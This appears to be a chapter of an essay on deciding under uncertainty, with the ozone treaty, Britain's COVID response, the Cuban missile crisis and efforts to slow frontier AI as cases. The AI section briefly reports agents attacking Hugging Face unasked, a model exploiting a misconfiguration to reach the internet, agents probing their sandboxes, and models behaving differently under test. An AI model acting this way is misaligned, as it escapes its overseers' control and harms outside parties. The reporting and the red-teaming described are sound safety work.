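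People can also set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. A nuclear war would be terrible for people alive today, whatever its effects over the next million years. This reasoning may not satisfy someone who cares equally about all future people, but it is enough for a government with a duty to its citizens. Whether knowledge can help prevent a catastrophe is also a separate question from whether preventing it is best for the whole future. Cluelessness still matters over shorter periods, because a precaution can backfire within a decade for reasons nobody considered.

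### Planning without prediction

Robert Lempert and Michael Schlesinger suggest in *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* (2000) that planners should ask what to do given that they can't predict the future, instead of asking what is likely to happen. Economists' estimates of what the Kyoto climate treaty would cost the United States about ten years later had ranged from 3% of national income to a slight gain. A plan that is best on one such estimate may be bad on another, and its opponents can always choose different assumptions that are just as plausible.

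Lempert and his colleagues at RAND therefore developed robust decision making. Scientific American's *Shaping the Future* (2005), which he wrote with Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, applies the method to economic growth and pollution:

1. Planners decide which results they care about, such as income or life expectancy, and choose some plans to test.
2. They run a computer model under a great many combinations of assumptions. The model in the article had 41 uncertain quantities, including how fast economies would grow and how fast pollution per unit of output would fall.
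3. In each simulated future, the computer compares every plan with the one that would have been best there. The difference is the plan's regret.
4. The computer searches for futures in which a plan does badly.
5. Planners change the plan to cope with those futures and test it again.
6. If no plan does well everywhere, the computer works out how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify a different choice. Officials then decide.

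Continuing existing policy worked well if technology reduced pollution faster than the economy grew, and badly otherwise. A crash programme prevented disaster but could cost far more than necessary. The planners then tried strict limits on pollution that relaxed if they became too expensive. This plan did better than either of the others, but it performed poorly if cleaner technology turned out to be extremely expensive.

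A small invented example shows how regret works. A government faces a danger that may turn out to be mild, bad or catastrophic, and it can wait, take modest measures or take full precautions. A fourth plan starts with small preparations and expands them if a warning signal appears. The table gives the loss from each plan, with its regret in brackets:

| Plan | Mild | Bad | Catastrophic | Worst regret |
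|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 60 (20) | 1,000 (880) | 880 |
| Modest measures | 20 (20) | 40 (0) | 300 (180) | 180 |
| Full precautions | 100 (100) | 100 (60) | 120 (0) | 100 |
| Plan with a trigger | 30 (30) | 50 (10) | 160 (40) | 40 |

Waiting has a regret of 880 in the catastrophic future because it loses 1,000 there, while full precautions would have lost 120. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed around 1950 that people who don't know the probabilities could choose the plan whose worst regret is smallest. If the government knows only the first three plans, it would choose full precautions. Once it thinks of the trigger plan, its worst regret falls from 100 to 40, although it knows no more about the future. The trigger plan isn't the best in any of the three futures.

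People who disagree about the odds may also be able to agree on this plan. Its expected loss is lower than that of waiting or modest measures if the probability of the catastrophic future is above about 7%, and lower than that of full precautions if the probability is below about 56%. Someone who puts the probability at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% should therefore both choose this plan. They would still have to forecast well enough to rule out probabilities such as 1% and 90%.

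The trigger also has to work. Suppose the plan loses 700 in the catastrophic future if the government misses the signal. It then does better than modest measures in that future only if the government catches the signal more than about 74% of the time. Catching the signal may be easier than forecasting decades ahead, because the government needs to recognise the danger only months or a few years before it arrives. This works for rising seas but wouldn't work for an engineered virus that spread before anyone detected it.

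A plan also can't be tested against futures that nobody has put into the model. Savage's rule has the further drawback of ignoring probabilities. If somebody adds an outlandish future in which a sensible plan fails badly, the rule may reject the plan however unlikely that future is. Lempert and Schlesinger also accept that being able to search for a robust strategy doesn't guarantee that one exists.

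### Do these methods improve real decisions?

There is little evidence that scenario exercises improve forecasts. Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* that they could make forecasts worse. Experts who had worked through many detailed stories about a country's future judged too many of them likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. This happened most to the open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters.

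Scenario planners can fairly answer that they want to prepare people for surprises, not to produce accurate probabilities. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf provide some support for this in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013). In their experiment, management students who did scenario planning were less influenced by how a choice was framed. But a student exercise is very different from a decision about pandemic defences, so the benefit may not carry over.

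Companies provide evidence about real decisions. *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum, 2018) assessed how well large firms prepared for the future in 2008 and looked at their results seven years later. The best-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than average, and their market value had grown much faster. However, well-managed firms may be better at both foresight and making money, and a firm can be profitable without being ready for a catastrophe. Firms can also carry out foresight exercises without using the results, as with the Australian companies that wrote climate scenarios mainly for disclosure.

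Public agencies have used robust methods on large problems, including water shortages in the Colorado River basin and the protection of Louisiana's coast. Officials evidently find the methods usable, but nobody seems to have compared these agencies with similar ones that used ordinary planning methods.

It would be hard to test whether robust planning reduces the risk of disasters. Suppose it halves a town's chance of a serious disaster over ten years, from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large an effect, researchers would have to follow about 430 towns that used robust planning and 430 that didn't for the full ten years. They couldn't make the same comparison for a global catastrophe, because there is only one world to study.

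## What happened when warnings and options were at hand

Nobody can run experiments on whole societies, so the next best evidence comes from history. Four useful cases are the ozone layer, COVID-19 in Britain, the Cuban missile crisis, and the recent attempts to slow down frontier AI (the most capable AI systems). The questions in each case are whether people knew of the danger, whether they knew of an option that would work, and whether they used it.

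Four cases can't prove a rule. If governments used a good option exactly half the time, there would still be about a 31% chance that they did so in at least three of four randomly chosen cases. These four also aren't a random sample, since historians write most about disasters and narrow escapes.

Avoided catastrophes are also hard to count. In the late 1990s, programmers around the world corrected software that stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong that day. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated, because the result would have looked much the same either way.

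### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested in *Nature* how the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

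Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone protects living things from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. Manufacturers could easily switch to cheap propellants such as butane, or sell pumps and roll-ons instead.

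CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, but they would have cost several times as much. The company largely stopped looking around 1980, when regulation began to seem less likely. Forecasts of ozone loss were also becoming less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979, but at only 2–4% in 1984.

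In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. Nobody had predicted this, because atmospheric models left out chemical reactions on icy clouds in the polar winter. A NASA satellite had measured the same low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. So experts had studied the danger for a decade and had good data, but were still unaware of its worst effect.

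DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would support international limits on CFCs. It said it could produce substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A global agreement also suited it better than another American law, because its European competitors would face the same costs. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and required regular scientific reviews so that members could tighten the limits. Members tightened them several times, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996.

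Governments would have had no reason to negotiate without Molina and Rowland's theory, but they signed before scientists had shown that chlorine was causing the ozone hole. Research flights produced the decisive evidence only that August and September, and the negotiators had deliberately kept the hole out of their discussions. Science also helped to strengthen the treaty. In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and within two weeks DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

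The science was the same for spray cans and refrigerators, but the United States removed CFCs from most spray cans within about four years and went on producing them for refrigerators for another 17. Cheap substitutes for use in spray cans probably explain much of that difference, but not all of it. European manufacturers could have used the same propellants, yet the European Community agreed only to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30%. Its consumers were less worried, and Britain and France had large chemical industries to protect.

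The treaty's expected benefits to the United States also far exceeded its cost. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official American estimates from the time that put the cost to the country at about $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, or roughly 65 times the cost. It therefore had good reason to act whatever other countries did, unlike the two rivals who each do better by racing.

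The threat of regulation also helped create the substitutes, because DuPont had little reason to develop an expensive alternative while customers could still buy CFCs. A government that delays regulation until a cheap remedy exists may therefore wait a long time.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. If countries keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the latest full assessment, published in 2022 and cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is expected at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress because weather affects it. WMO (2025) attributed the small ozone loss in 2024 partly to natural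 variation.

Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), assuming that CFC production would have grown by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. This assumes that nobody would have acted later, when the damage was obvious. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so even a prompt response then would have left people with many years of harm.

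### COVID-19 in Britain

British governments had known for years that a pandemic might kill hundreds of thousands of people. They ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks to the country, and their 2011 influenza strategy allowed for as many as 750,000 deaths. But in the 2017 national risk register, they expected an outbreak of any other new disease to kill up to 100 people.

In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for one, and drew 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020 officials had finished acting on only eight of them. Some staff had moved to preparing to leave the European Union without a deal.

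Officials failed to use much of what they learned from Cygnus, but the design of the exercise also limited what they could learn. It began in the seventh week of an imaginary outbreak, when the virus had already spread across the country. Participants practised coping with mass illness and death, and had no occasion to consider how to prevent them. The 2011 strategy also assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading. This was a reasonable view of influenza, which spreads so quickly that it is hard to trace contacts in time, but coronaviruses generally spread more slowly.

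Some officials had thought about coronaviruses. Earlier in 2016, a smaller exercise called Alice simulated a MERS outbreak, and its report recommended a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. South Korea had a MERS outbreak in 2015 and had since prepared to test people and trace their contacts on a large scale. A few people in the British government had heard of this option of large-scale testing and tracing, but it never became part of the main plan.

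Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic examined these preparations first. In *Module 1*, Hallett (2024), the judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had not considered a mandatory lockdown in any depth before 2020 and had no system for testing, tracing and isolating that they could expand quickly. Hallett also found that ministers received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options, and did too little to challenge the advice they got.

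The range may have been narrow partly because advisers waited for politicians to ask. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that he would have been very surprised if a scientific committee had proposed something as drastic as a lockdown in normal times without a request from a senior politician. But politicians are unlikely to ask about a measure that nobody has mentioned to them. This supports the view that unseen options are a danger in themselves, and shows that consulting experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

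An opinion piece in UnHerd (2024) instead interpreted Hallett's first report as an attack on lockdown itself. Hallett did criticise the government for adopting such a costly measure without considering its effects, but she is unlikely to have opposed lockdowns altogether. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, she concluded in a 2025 report that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 had "undoubtedly saved lives", and that an earlier and better-coordinated response would have saved more.

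The 2025 report covers what governments did after the virus appeared. In early 2020, all four UK governments underestimated the threat. According to NEN's *COVID verdict*, this was partly because the health department gave misleading assurances and many people believed the country was well prepared. By the time ministers first considered a mandatory lockdown, it was too late to avoid one.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* includes an estimate that locking down on 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the government did, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, or 48% of the total. The estimate comes from a model, and nobody can check it against an earlier lockdown that never happened. But a week matters because infections that double every three and a half days quadruple in that time. A government that has to work out its options during the emergency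 may therefore find that the milder ones no longer work.

A longer list of options might not have been enough. By September 2020 everyone in government knew about lockdowns. Cases were rising, and on 21 September the government's scientific advisers recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, rejected this. He had reasons to hesitate, since lockdowns did great harm to schools, businesses and people's mental health. He introduced a longer lockdown in England on 5 November, and the inquiry found that earlier action might have shortened or avoided this second lockdown.

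### The Cuban missile crisis

In September 1962 American intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because it had never put any outside its own territory and the risk seemed too great. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. President Kennedy learned of them two days later and secretly recorded most of the meetings that followed. The recordings are better evidence than the participants' memoirs, in which they tend to sound wiser. Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts in *The Kennedy Tapes* (1997).

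On the first morning, Kennedy and his advisers mostly discussed how much to attack. They could bomb only the missiles, bomb Soviet aircraft and air defences as well, or invade Cuba. Kennedy said they were certainly going to bomb the missiles. That evening Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested a course between military action and diplomacy, in which the navy would stop ships from carrying more weapons to Cuba while American planes kept watch.

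Over the next two days several advisers began to favour this blockade. Some objected that a surprise attack on a small country would resemble Pearl Harbor. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, thought a blockade would be less likely to provoke Soviet leaders into a hasty response. Late on 18 October Kennedy recorded that opinion had shifted away from an air strike. The military chiefs still wanted one, but on 21 October the general who would have commanded it said that he could expect to destroy at most 90% of the known missiles.

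Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. It could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but he could still attack later if it failed, whereas an air strike would have been irreversible. Kennedy had six days to decide because his government had kept its discovery of the missiles secret. In December he said that his government would probably have chosen less prudently if it had had to act within the first 24 hours.

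The blockade wasn't enough to end the crisis. On 27 October Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, publicly demanded that the United States remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had helped him find the option of a blockade, but most of them objected to this exchange and nearly talked him out of it. They feared it would look like a betrayal of an ally, while Kennedy argued that most people would consider it a fair trade. His brother Robert secretly promised the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would leave Turkey within a few months, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

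The Americans also lacked crucial facts. They believed about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, but there were more than 40,000. They had not confirmed that any nuclear warheads had arrived, and did not know that these troops had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons, made for use on or near a battlefield. An invasion force would have been an obvious target. McNamara learned about these weapons only in 1992, at a conference in Havana. Khrushchev had told his commander not to use them without permission from Moscow, but it's uncertain whether the commander would or could have obeyed during an invasion.

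American ships enforcing the blockade dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one member of the crew, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Historians dispute the details, but if the account is roughly right, the crisis ended peacefully partly by luck, and its outcome is weak evidence that Kennedy's choice of a blockade was safe.

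This case supports searching for options more strongly than it supports forecasting. The American forecast was wrong, and Kennedy never learned some of the most important facts, but a few days of discussion gave him an alternative that was less likely to end in disaster if those facts were unfavourable. Better intelligence might still have helped, since fewer of Kennedy's advisers would probably have favoured an invasion if they had known about the tactical weapons. But they might instead have wanted to bomb the weapons before anyone could use them.

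### Slowing down frontier AI

People have published detailed warnings about advanced AI for years. In April 2025, a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies use AI to speed up AI research until they can barely follow what their systems are doing. In one ending, the United States and China keep racing, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the leading American company slows down in time. Governments write such scenarios too. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a future in which economies grow quickly, but many people lose their jobs and competition weakens safety.

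Experts and superforecasters still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to attack it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he has an interest in how governments regulate the industry. But he also reports similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

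#### Plans for a slowdown

Slowing AI development is already a known policy option. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation anyone can use to train an AI system. Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking the specialised chips that such training requires. People could keep using existing AI.

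In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed its warning with *AI 2040*, which recommends rather than predicts a scenario called "Plan A". In this scenario the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries keep developing AI, but slowly, while the two governments check on each other. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the most dangerous stage of development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

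*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the case that governments could verify such an agreement. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project that relied on smuggled chips would be too slow to catch up.

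The planners themselves put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at only 5–20%. Even if it does, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thinks there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The plan could still be worth writing. Suppose that without it the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and that publishing it makes such an agreement 1 percentage point more likely. The overall chance of catastrophe then falls by

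1% × (50% − 15%) = 0.35%

or about one in 300, which is a lot for a document. This is the kind of unlikely good outcome that Drexler thinks people neglect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* likewise presents the plan as a positive vision that should prompt people to ask what their own plan is.

But governments won't necessarily want an agreement just because they can check it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A avoids the hardest question, how the United States and China would divide power. The plan would let Chinese companies catch up, which Washington would probably reject. Beijing would see an agreement that instead preserved a decisive American lead as a way to contain China. The plan needs terms that both governments would accept more than it needs a description of the monitoring equipment.

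#### What companies did

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, but it dropped this promise when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario about such a pause, quotes the revised policy. If Anthropic has a lead over its competitors, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses the lead. In the scenario, a pause costs the company perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day, which would come to about $120 billion over two months.

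More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies then signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI. The AI Daily Brief lists the main criticisms: the signatories were naive about China, they might want regulation that favours their employers, and they were asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop by itself. The last criticism leaves out the difference between one company stopping and all of them stopping, which matters a great deal to companies that fear losing a race.

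In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second may need a change in the law, because competition rules restrict agreements between rival companies. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

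Earlier proposals for a pause did not persuade Amodei. He argues that researchers could not have done much with extra time in 2023, because AI systems were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people now. He believes that one or two extra years would now greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a slowdown is a better option now than it was in 2023, though people already knew about it then.

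OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, it had its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the organisations had not verified the fixes.

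Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an incident of its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start training its next model in January at the earliest, not in November. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 employees from work on AI capabilities to alignment and security. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

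How much this would slow things down depends on how often companies release models. If a company finished a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of such research about 15% of the time. A 90-day wait would keep it out nearly all the time, so the company would have to use the previous model.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic can check when training was supposed to begin, and the company had already told investors in an October filing about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and can therefore go ahead. Its share price rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though some of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the shares. A delay that costs a company little is useful, but it doesn't show what the company would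 do if restraint became expensive.

Other critics object to the whole strategy. Amodei hopes a leading company can persuade the rest to adopt its safety practices. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's own standards are far too low and that it encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing itself. The critics in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) instead fear that a slowdown would protect the largest companies from smaller ones trying to catch up.

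#### What governments did

In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries planned to hold a formal dialogue by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

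Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described plans to discuss how to test advanced models before release and keep them under human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. They have not agreed to limit the pace of development. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing disputes over American restrictions on advanced chip sales.

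ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions one of the main arguments against slowing down, that China would catch up. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and techniques. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. With limits on computing power, the United States would lose some of its lead, but probably not all of it.

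These estimates are uncertain, and a long slowdown would give China more time to develop without American help. But if ChinaTalk is roughly right, the United States could begin to slow down without waiting for an agreement. Better knowledge could change the government's decision in this case, because it may be wrong about how much it would lose by slowing down.

#### Existing, missing and declined options

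Some options are ready to use. Companies can delay training, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. They can also give outsiders access to their work. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The United States and China can exchange information about incidents once they set up the channel they have agreed on.

Other options need more work. Engineers have outlined ways to monitor chips and data centres, but rival governments have not yet started using a complete system. Researchers also lack reliable tests of whether a powerful model is safe, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Without such tests, a company that pauses can't easily tell when to start again. OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes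 relative to people, which would require a way to compare the two. That comparison would be even harder to make than a safety test.

A third group is options that people know about and have declined. Trump has rejected a government brake on AI. Anthropic gave up its earlier promise to pause, and Amodei calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks AI will bring great benefits and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Some of these decisions might change if the missing tools existed. A government that could verify what China was doing would have less reason to fear being cheated. But verification wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the danger is small, or who wants to win the race for its own sake.

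### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in how much one party could achieve alone. The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, and the British government could have built a contact-tracing system on its own. Kennedy needed an agreement, but only with Khrushchev. A lasting slowdown of AI would probably require several companies and at least two governments to cooperate.

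The cases also differ in how much time people had. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, long enough for companies to begin developing substitutes. Kennedy had days, but he could use them to think because not all the missiles were ready yet. British ministers had a few weeks in early 2020 and spent much of that time believing they already had a good plan.

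| Case | Did people know of the danger? | Did they know of a workable option? | Did they use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Yes, in theory from 1974, but nobody predicted the Antarctic hole | Yes for spray cans; substitutes for other uses came later, encouraged by regulation | Yes, partly from 1978 and worldwide after 1987 |
| COVID-19 in Britain | Yes for influenza; they underestimated other new diseases | Mostly not in the main plan before 2020; yes by that autumn | Late in March 2020, and late again that autumn |
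| Cuban missile crisis | Yes from 16 October, but not the tactical nuclear weapons | Not at first; the blockade emerged within days | Yes, along with a secret trade and some luck |
| Slowing frontier AI, to December 2026 | Partly; experts dispute the size of the danger | Partly; company delays are possible, but international verification is unfinished | Only in short, voluntary delays; the US president has refused to brake |
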